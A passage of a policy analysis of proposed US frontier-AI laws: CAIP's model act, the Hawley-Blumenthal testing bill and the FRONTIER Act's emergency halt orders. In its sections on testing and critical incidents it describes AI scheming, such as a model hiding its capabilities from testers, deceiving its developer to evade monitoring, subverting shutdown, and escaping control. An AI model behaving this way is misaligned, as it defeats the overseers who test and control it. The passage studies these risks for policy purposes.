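Mowshowitz didn't think fixed rules would solve this, because a developer determined to get around them would find a way. Rules that apply regardless of how responsible a company is have to work on the least responsible one, so they would have to be much stricter for everyone. Discretion allows lighter rules for companies that deserve trust, but someone has to decide which companies those are. Mowshowitz uneasily favored broad discretion with more guidance from Congress. Jules Robins, the only other person who answered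 his request to read the bill, was more enthusiastic but shared his worry that the system would depend heavily on senior officials who believed in its purpose. Robins liked that a second official would have legal standing to challenge an Administrator who wasn't cautious enough.

Models with public weights would have trouble getting a deployment permit, since their developers can't trace users, monitor them or shut the model down. The draft requires the judges to weigh the benefits of open development fairly against the risk that nobody could remove a dangerous model from the market, and it forbids automatic refusals. Mowshowitz concluded that this requirement was an empty gesture, because by his count an open model could never meet five of the eight deployment criteria. He argued that if a model really is of high concern, publishing its weights has to be illegal.

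Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, he complained that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe called this false in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, pointing out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. Neither point rebuts the complaint. An open-source developer might not be under a flat legal duty to track its users, but it would lose marks for not doing so.

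The two also disagreed about harmless software. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons, and Green-Lowe replied that the act explicitly exempts weather models. On Mowshowitz's reading, weather models, self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators get a fast track rather than an exemption, with a form of less than two pages. Robins saw a different problem with sorting models by purpose. A system built only to predict supply and demand might need to forecast most of what happens on Earth, which would hardly make it narrow.

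### The emergency powers

Permits take months. For anything faster, the draft lets the President declare an emergency over a risk to national security from AI. According to Mowshowitz, the declaration can last up to a year, and only Congress can extend it. While it is in force, the government may:

- suspend permits;
- stop any activity related to frontier AI;
- require safety precautions;
- seize model weights;
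- limit access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium;
- do anything else consistent with the act that the Administrator considers necessary against "an imminent major security risk".

The last item gives the Administrator broad discretion once the President has made the declaration. According to *Reason*, the Administrator could, among other things, seize and destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from a building, and call on the FBI and the federal marshals.

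The Administrator could also act before the President did. Chilson wrote that the Administrator alone could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe answered that these powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval. He corrected only the length of the shutdown, so both seem to agree that one appointed official could start it. By Green-Lowe's and Mowshowitz's figures, an emergency halt could last two months on the Administrator's authority and up to a year on the President's, after which it would need a vote in Congress.

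Mowshowitz says he hates states of emergency because a government that may break its own rules in an emergency has a reason to create one. But he asks the critics what they would want a President to do about a model that posed an imminent threat, since waiting for Congress to pass a law would be a poor plan. He also suspects that a President would act with or without a statute, so he thinks it is better to set out the power in law.

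This is a good argument for being able to stop one company's model at once, but a weaker one for a year-long moratorium on the whole industry. A moratorium would also stop companies whose models nobody suspected of anything, and Congress can usually vote in less than a year if the danger is real. When the FAA grounded one type of aircraft in 2019, it let the others keep flying. A closer parallel to a moratorium might be 11 September 2001, when the agency ordered every civilian aircraft in US airspace to land, but commercial flights began to return two days later.

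A person would commit a felony by failing to take steps within their power to comply with an emergency order, training a model after the panel had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, or lying on an application. Mowshowitz gives the sentence for these felonies as 10 to 25 years, while the maximum under S. 5616 is 10. He thought the penalties were probably fine, since the government would have to prove that the person knew what they were doing.

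Mowshowitz was more troubled by the lesser offences. Working on a frontier model without ever applying for a permit is a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail, but going ahead after being refused one is a felony, so a developer that expected a refusal would do better not to apply. Deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score is also a misdemeanour, and Mowshowitz wanted it to be a felony. The start-up in the example had to halt only because it honestly reported a score of 82%, and a score of 79% would have let it continue training without permits.

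The draft also creates civil liability. Private citizens and the government could sue, and a developer might have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless. Publishing a model as open source would be no defence. Mowshowitz favoured strict liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

### The ratchet and the severability clause

An agency can also halt models gradually, by tightening its rules until fewer models qualify. CAIP's model act would make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The Administrator would have to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate, but would have no duty to relax any that had become unnecessary. A court could weaken or set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule only with clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the Administrator had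 exceeded the agency's authority.

Chilson called this a one-way ratchet. A commenter with more sympathy for the project also called it that, on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*. The commenter counted at least 50 legal devices in the draft that federal law had never used, and thought it unwise to try them all at once because when something failed, nobody would know which one was to blame.

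Mowshowitz had skipped these sections as boilerplate but went back to them after Chilson's attack, and he accepted some of the criticism. Under the Congressional Review Act, a major new rule normally waits 60 days so that Congress can review it, and an agency may not reissue a rejected rule in substantially the same form. CAIP's draft would let the Administrator skip the wait when a major security risk required it, which Mowshowitz thought reasonable because Congress could still vote the rule down afterwards. But the draft would also treat a rule as new if one important threshold or consequence had changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^24, the agency could reissue it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed.

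He defended the severability clause. Most large laws have one, so that the rest of the law survives if a court finds part of it unconstitutional. CAIP's version opens with a warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. CAIP then asks the courts to keep the rest of the act only where that helps to reduce major security risks, and to amend an unconstitutional part if removing it would leave the act ineffective. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, read this as a claim that AI is too frightening for the Constitution to apply.

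Mowshowitz had the same first impression but changed his mind. The clause directs judges to go as far as the Constitution allows and no further, and he thought it sensible for Congress to say what it would want if courts struck down part of its law. He wondered whether he was missing something, and he probably was, because American courts sometimes read a law narrowly to save it but generally refuse to rewrite one. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to rewrite a federal statute on videos of animal cruelty because doing so would intrude on the legislature's work. The clause will therefore most likely be less useful than CAIP hoped, though it is also not as sinister as Mittelsteadt thought.

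Will Duffield of the Cato Institute considered the whole permit system an unconstitutional prior restraint, an objection that also applies to other proposals. Others called the draft incompetent. Mowshowitz tested that claim by giving the draft, without sharing his own opinion, to an acquaintance who works on political causes unrelated to AI. The acquaintance said it was professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1". The acquaintance's main objection was to creating a new agency, since an existing one would already have staff, offices and enforcement experience.

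### The 2025 revision

CAIP published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. CAIP meant it to appeal more to Republicans, who by then held the White House and both chambers of Congress. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that private auditors would do much of the work the earlier draft had given to panels of judges. Before a developer could get a permit to deploy a frontier model, independent auditors would have to confirm that its safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe. A smaller federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit.

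A model would therefore still stay off the market until officials approved it, but private auditors would now examine it first. Private firms can hire specialists more easily than a government agency can, and MIRI had wanted outside auditors for the senators' framework too. But an auditor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, so the scheme depends on how well the office that checks the audits does its job. Also, by the time of an audit just before deployment, someone may already have stolen the weights, or the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

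The revision dropped the low threshold. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, along with makers of narrow AI. At the prices used above, $1 billion buys about 9 × 10^26 operations, roughly 900 times the old medium-concern line. This fully answers the complaint about start-ups, but it means the act can miss capable models that are cheap to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which came close to the best American models on many tests, had cost about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and the price of the chips, but an American company working as cheaply could spend many times as much and stay exempt. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the 2024 draft would have covered a model like it.

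The 2025 version keeps the emergency powers and adds compensation for innocent parties. A cloud company would be an obvious candidate if the government shut down its data centre because of a model a customer was running there. Compensation makes the powers fairer, and perhaps easier, to use, since officials have less reason to hesitate if they know bystanders will be paid. The 2025 version also sets minimum standards of physical security and cybersecurity for AI data centres, whose operators would have to know who their customers were.

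The Center for AI Policy acknowledged on its *Model Legislation* (2025) page that the draft was ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but called it something like the minimum needed to give humanity a reasonable chance. The group was willing to accept weaker legislation in the meantime and had endorsed S. 5616, which would let officials prohibit a model's release but would give them no emergency powers.

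CAIP did not last long enough to lobby for the new version. Kraus told newsletter readers in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it had run out of money, only weeks after the new version came out. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the closure in June 2025. In CAIP's last normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what the act would cost the government and the industry. Former staff blamed the closure partly on their own hiring mistakes and partly on donors who preferred to fund research over lobbying. The 2024 draft had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson attacked it. Any influence on later bills would be hard to trace, because CAIP had told congressional offices that they could use any parts they liked without crediting it.

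## Mandatory testing before release: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A licensing agency can't refuse a dangerous model unless it knows how to recognise one, and CAIP's draft left officials to work out much of that as they went along. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, took a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, the government would first measure the danger, and companies would be legally required to cooperate. Congress would choose the permanent powers once it had the results.

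The stated purpose in the U.S. Senate text is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. It makes sense to gather evidence first, because the licensing proposals had to define in advance which risks counted, and MIRI and the four senators had disagreed about that. Test results could help resolve the disagreement before Congress writes an answer into a statute that it may not reopen for decades. But collecting them takes time, and developers would keep releasing stronger models in the meantime.

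### What developers must hand over

The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, so a capable model trained with less computation, like DeepSeek's V3, would fall outside it. The duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system, which would include a company that heavily retrained another developer's published model.

The Energy Secretary may propose a new definition by rule, but the rule has no effect until Congress passes a joint resolution approving it and the resolution becomes law. Most agency rules take effect unless Congress stops them. In practice, a new threshold would need the same votes as a new statute, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* presented the procedure as a way to keep the threshold up to date. Congress would at least have a finished rule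 to vote on, whereas S. 5616 provides only for recommendations.

The bill would require each covered developer to participate in a new testing programme at the Energy Department and to provide any material the programme needs when the Secretary requests it. That could include the model's code, training data, weights and interface, along with details of its architecture and training. Nobody could deploy a covered system, including by publishing its weights, without complying with both requirements.

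Violating either duty, or the bar on deployment, carries a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, less than 3% of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025. It therefore seems doubtful that the fine would deter the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business, though Biometric Update thought it probably would. The bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be higher, but it includes no prison terms like those in S. 5616.

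As in S. 5616, a company's own use of its model isn't deployment, so it could run an untested model internally indefinitely. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an otherwise enthusiastic analysis, criticises the bill for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill doesn't require automatic disclosure at those stages, but developers must provide material on request whether or not they deploy a model. A company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and it faces the daily fine for refusing a request even if it never releases anything. The Secretary could therefore probably demand the weights of a model that existed only inside the company, but might not know to ask, because the developer has no duty to tell anyone about the model.

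### What the department would test for

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. Its red teams, testers who act as attackers, would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. They would have to try jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) at least as good as those they expect in the real world. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations, presumably in which the assessors don't know whose model they are testing.

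The tests are meant to show how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines as an incident involving:

- loss of control;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another enemy of the government turns the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets;
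- scheming behaviour;
- an attempt at any of these.

The bill gives loss of control seven alternative meanings. Some are alarming, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism, but others would cover everyday faults. A system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators" could be a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French. In this bill, the broad definition affects only what the testers count, and they can separate trivial cases from serious ones in their reports. It would matter much more in a law that let officials halt a model because of an incident. The item on labour markets is harder to deal with. A test can show which tasks a model performs well, but the effect on jobs depends on how employers use the model after its release.

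Scheming means that a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for instance by hiding its true capabilities and objectives. It is also the item most likely to make the tests unreliable, because a model that hides its abilities from its developer may hide them from the department too. Testers who have the model's weights can do more to detect hidden abilities than testers who can only send it questions. They can retrain the model on a task to see whether a hidden ability appears, or examine its internal calculations.

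Even a model that doesn't deceive its testers can be dangerous in ways that nobody thought to test. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI cautioned that testing before deployment is important but "not enough" and urged lawmakers to add adverse-event reporting. S. 2938 defines adverse incidents at length but doesn't require developers to report any that occur.

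### Whether a model can fail the test

As worded, the bill lets a developer that takes part in testing release its model even if the model does badly. It bars deployment only when a developer is breaking one of its two duties, and neither duty depends on the test results. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the Secretary no power to refuse a release. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks and write containment protocols, but those protocols are only "recommended".

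Under the Act, a company that handed over everything could release its model the morning after the red team reported that it would help an attacker break into a power grid, and the company would owe nothing. If a company with a harmless model refused to hand over its training data because it feared copyright suits, it could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million for every day it refused.

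Several press reports described the bill as stricter than its text. Nextgov reported that it would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria", and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment". The announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), was closer to the text, describing a requirement to submit product information before deployment. MIRI, which would have welcomed a tougher law, also described the requirement as disclosure before deployment.

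The best argument for the stricter reading is that the bill doesn't define "participate", so a Secretary might try to require developers to follow the department's safety recommendations as part of participating. But the bill gives the Secretary express power to make rules only about the definition of a covered system, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The bill also requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements to Congress later, which would be odd if the bill already created a licence.

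Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reported. The bill contains no veto, but the department could achieve some of the same effect by delaying. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, no limit on how much material the Secretary can request, and no appeals procedure. If participating means completing the tests, a slow or hostile department could hold up a model for months. If it means only making the model available, an overworked department would let some models through untested. A time limit like the 90 days in S. 5616 would remove much of this uncertainty. Without one, a company's best remedy would probably be to sue over unreasonable delay.

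If a test revealed an immediate danger, the department could warn the developer and give Congress options for dealing with it, but the bill would not let officials stop the release while Congress decided what to do.

### The plan for a permanent law

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI, and then update it at least once a year. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months to test models and write up the results.

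The first part of the plan would report what the tests found about weaponisation, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decisions and the automation of AI development. Based on those findings, the Secretary would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures. The plan would also have to outline automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and propose ways to keep the rules current as training becomes more efficient. It would suggest whether this work needs a new office, a new agency or more money. Much of what CAIP wanted Congress to enact in 2024 could therefore return as recommendations in the plan.

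The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and it might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Reason found the nationalisation clause ominous, while MIRI took it as a sign that the senators were serious about the danger. The clause authorises only a study, so to take over a company the government would need other legal authority, most likely a new Act of Congress.

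The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill doesn't repeal the developers' duties then, but they would presumably have no effect without a programme to participate in. Congress would also never have to vote on the Secretary's plan. The government could have seven years of test reports and still no power to halt a model, which is a serious weakness in a scheme that postpones the hard choices. MIRI saw the bill as a first step and wanted the plan to also cover superintelligence projects abroad.

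### Testing without compulsion

S. 2938 depends on compulsion, in contrast to two bills from 2024. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* would have created a centre in the Commerce Department to evaluate AI systems and help develop voluntary standards. The centre would have had no new enforcement power and no right to demand data, and no federal, state or local agency could have used what a company shared with it to regulate that company. That restriction might have made companies more willing to share information, but the Hawley–Blumenthal approach is the reverse, since the purpose of its data is to help Congress regulate.

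The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have put a risk evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, as S. 2938 would. Its list of dangers included deceiving a human operator. It placed no duties on private developers, but it would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for all the department's AI work, whereas S. 2938 authorises no money. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have authorised $10 million for one year. Both of those earlier bills lapsed with the 118th Congress.

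Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the compulsory version of the testing programme in a much larger proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The programme was already in the outline her office published in December 2025, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Her office released the legal text on 18 March 2026 in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That week she became a cosponsor of S. 2938, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

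Title VI of the draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office copies the programme almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold, the list of incidents, the bar on deployment and the minimum fine. So a model that tested badly could still go on sale under Blackburn's draft too. Elsewhere, the draft would write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law, without giving it new enforcement power, and set up voluntary tests run jointly by the Commerce and Energy departments. Developers might have little reason to take part in these, since the Energy Department would already be running the compulsory tests.

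### The weights and the department

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, attacked these provisions in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). Its criticisms of Title VI apply equally to S. 2938. Model weights can hold the results of billions of dollars of research, and foreign governments want them, so giving the government a copy creates another target for theft.

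The think tank pointed to past breaches at the Energy Department. Intruders got into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In 2020, Russian intelligence compromised business networks at the department and at its nuclear weapons agency. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

This is a serious objection, although the record doesn't show how safe the weights would be on a classified machine with no internet connection. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no rules for storing the weights and adds no protection for trade secrets. Blackburn's draft exempts confidential material in its voluntary programmes from public disclosure and limits who can see it, but the part of Title VI on handing over material has no such protections. Existing federal law protects trade secrets to some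 extent, and Congress could easily add a rule about storage.

The bill sets out what the Secretary "may" request, so the Secretary could also leave the weights with the developer and have government testers work on the developer's machines whenever that was enough. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a model whose weights the developer was about to publish anyway.

The other main complaint is about capacity. The Foundation for American Innovation called the programme an unfunded mandate and asked why the Energy Department should duplicate CAISI, which already works with frontier developers. It preferred CAISI's voluntary testing, which it described as a "healthy equilibrium". Ninety days is very little time to hire red teams that can match skilled attackers, especially without new money.

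According to the 2024 Department of Energy AI Act, the department already had 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The laboratories also have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supported strengthening the department's testing. Senator Ben Ray Luján's office said the sponsors of an earlier testing bill, who included Blackburn, wanted to combine the Energy Department's expertise with that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency.

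Hawley and Blumenthal have mostly defended mandatory testing in general, and have said less about where the weights would go or who would pay. Blumenthal argued in 2025 that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). This fairly answers the think tank's preference for voluntary testing, since a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when its results become embarrassing, but it doesn't answer the objection about theft. The bill would have the Secretary tell Congress within a year what funding or new agency the work required, which would be too late for the first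 round of tests.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed S. 2938 in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. On 16 September 2026, the group and a coalition of others asked Senate leaders to go further, with binding safety standards and independent evaluations before internal as well as external deployment (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They complained that AI companies had not been open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, which S. 2938 would let a company keep using without a test.

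At a Senate hearing two weeks later, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, also recommended requiring evaluations during development and internal use. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 at the same hearing. Other senators were choosing a halt power without waiting for test results. Stan reported that the bill Senate negotiators were drafting that month would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies.

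## Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary: the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. Under their bill, a company could build and sell a frontier model without asking permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop if the model became an immediate danger. The company would also have to publish its risk assessments, report serious incidents and, if it was big enough, undergo audits. The senators' frameworks would instead have required a licence, which delays every model while officials check it, including the many harmless ones, and neither framework provided a way to stop a model once it was licensed.

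The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Rep. Jay Obernolte argued in a release from his office that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". The newsletter Policy Gradients called the emergency authority a "unique provision", although two other House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

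This approach makes most sense if dangers tend to appear during testing or use, early enough for someone to act. It works badly for a model with public weights, which no order can recall. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that the bill leaves companies to weigh the harms and benefits of releasing a high-risk model when they have a strong incentive to release it. The group gave the sponsors credit for including a way to halt deployment.

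### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives text sorts developers by size, and each tier takes on the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
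| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department; report about every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the same period, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence |

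Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident can qualify even if nobody was hurt. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while still being quite dangerous. The IVO would see unredacted records, talk to staff and report at least every six months to the company and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

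A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without registering, and the fine for breaking this rule is $10,000 a day. Registration is a little like a licence, but the bill gives officials no ground for refusing it, and the company only has to file its details, including its main owners, and pay a fee.

A company has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory with no product or revenue would stay in the bottom tier even if it spent $20 billion on training. It would have to report incidents but would need no safety framework, audit or IVO. The Under Secretary can't correct this by rule, because the bill lets the official raise the thresholds but not lower them. MIRI had wanted a compute threshold that could be lowered.

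### What the Secretary must find

Section 8 lets the Secretary order a halt. To use this power in full, the Secretary must find in writing that a developer's work on a model, or its release or internal use of the model, presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The potential harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate frauds wouldn't add up to a catastrophe under this definition, and neither would a fall in share prices. The model must also contribute materially to the harm in one of these ways:

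- by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an IVO discovers that ordinary customers can get past a model's safeguards and have it write working code for attacks on power grids, and that no publicly available tool does this as well. A long blackout could easily cost more than $1 billion. The Secretary would have a reasonable case under the first item, even if no attacker had yet tried to use the model this way.

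The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. On a literal reading, the chance has to exist now, but the disaster could be a year away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, since Congress would have chosen the word for a reason.

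The written finding must give the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of risk, the department must apply them and attach the results. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary, who is meant to be the department's AI specialist, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

### What an order can reach

An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or its use inside the company, whereas S. 5616 and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill would bar only deployment.

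The Secretary may limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to cases where a specified safeguard is missing, instead of shutting down the whole model. In the power-grid case, the Secretary could leave the model running for most people and block its coding tools for customers the company hadn't vetted. A narrow order does less harm to uninvolved users, so it should be easier to issue early and to defend later.

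The bill extends an order to modified versions of the model, including those further trained, compressed by storing the weights less precisely (quantization), trimmed by removing some weights (pruning) or merged with another model. An order that covered only one exact set of weights would be easy to evade, because a little extra training produces a different set.

The order also covers derived models. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, and the new model picks up many of the same abilities. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order covers any such model developed after the company receives the order, if the halted model supplied a substantial part of the training material. The Secretary can add earlier derived models by name. The provision refers to "any model", so it would presumably include small ones trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

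These rules determine which models the order covers, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. It would probably bind a cloud company that knowingly kept hosting the model for the developer, but it would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had downloaded public weights a month earlier.

### From notice to a final order

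The Secretary must issue a provisional order before a final one. The provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, without the full written finding or the technical assessment.

Normally the Secretary must notify the developer before issuing an order and give it a chance to respond and cure the problem. In the example, the company might repair the safeguard or cut off the accounts that were getting past it, and no order would be necessary. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so this stage could be as short as an afternoon. If the danger is too imminent to wait even that long, the Secretary can issue the order at once but must explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to cure afterward.

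The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to hold the hearing and rule. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and must demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, and the standard may not be very demanding.

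The Secretary also decides the outcome, although a hearing officer whom the Secretary picks may conduct the hearing. An airline that contests an FAA emergency order gets a ruling within days from a separate agency on whether there is an emergency. An AI company could wait 40 days for a ruling, which would come from the same department that issued the order.

A provisional order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it sooner. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force, and only after ruling on any request for a hearing. The two limits interact, as these timelines show:

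| Event | Slow ruling | Quick ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the provisional order | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer requests a hearing | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Secretary rules | Day 40 | Day 20 |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 27 |
| Period in which a final order can issue | Days 40 to 45 | Days 20 to 27 |
| Latest date a first final order can end without renewal | Day 135 | Day 117 |

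If both sides use all the time they have, the ruling comes on day 40. The seven days allowed after a ruling would end on day 47, but the provisional order expires on day 45, so the Secretary has five days to issue a final order, which then runs for 90 days. If the ruling comes on day 20, the seven-day limit applies and the provisional order lapses on day 27. A quick ruling for the government therefore requires the department to finish its written finding sooner.

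The provisional order would lapse on day 45 even if the department delayed the hearing, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. A Secretary who missed that deadline could not issue a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

If the developer doesn't request a hearing, a final order can follow as soon as the 10 days end. If the developer wins its hearing, the order could still remain in effect for another week, although the Secretary would have to rescind it if the risk didn't exist.

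The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, so the Secretary can't just repeat the original reasons after the company has changed its safeguards. Still, a model that nobody could make safe might stay off the market for years under a power meant for emergencies.

### Why the courts have to wait

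Courts can generally review an agency's action only once it is final. The FRONTIER Act declares that a provisional order is not final, and it separately removes the courts' jurisdiction to block or suspend one before a final order is issued. Until then, the department may not have finished its assessment, so a judge would be reviewing an incomplete case. An injunction could also put the model back in use during the weeks when officials knew least about it.

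The exception is for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. Congress has good reason to allow these claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court warned that a law barring courts from hearing constitutional claims at all would raise a serious constitutional question. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), it let companies challenge an agency's structure in court before the agency's proceedings against them had ended.

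So on day 1 a company could argue that the Constitution requires a hearing before the government shuts down a product, but it could not ask a judge to decide that officials had misread a test. It is less clear whether the company could claim that a particular order violated its right to free speech, because the exception covers challenges to the section and to the Secretary's authority but doesn't mention individual orders.

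Courts can review a provisional order only after the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary halted a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on whether the evidence justified it. OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue averaged about $1.6 billion every 45 days, so an order covering all of a company's models could do a lot of financial damage in that time. Congress could fix this by letting courts review an order after it lapses, which would not put a dangerous model back into use.

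Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge reviews whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, and may have to uphold an order despite disagreeing with it. Either side can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, although a 90-day order could easily expire first.

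### Ending an order, and breaking one

Every order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, or the relevant part of it, when the developer meets those conditions or the risk has otherwise ended. The developer can apply for rescission, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary can quickly dismiss repeat applications that contain nothing new.

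Congress would learn of an order sooner than the public. The Secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days, report within a week of its end, and report twice a year on the overall use of the power. The public would see final orders, renewals and rescissions, with trade secrets and sensitive security details removed. The Secretary would have no duty to publish a provisional order, so one that lapsed might never become public.

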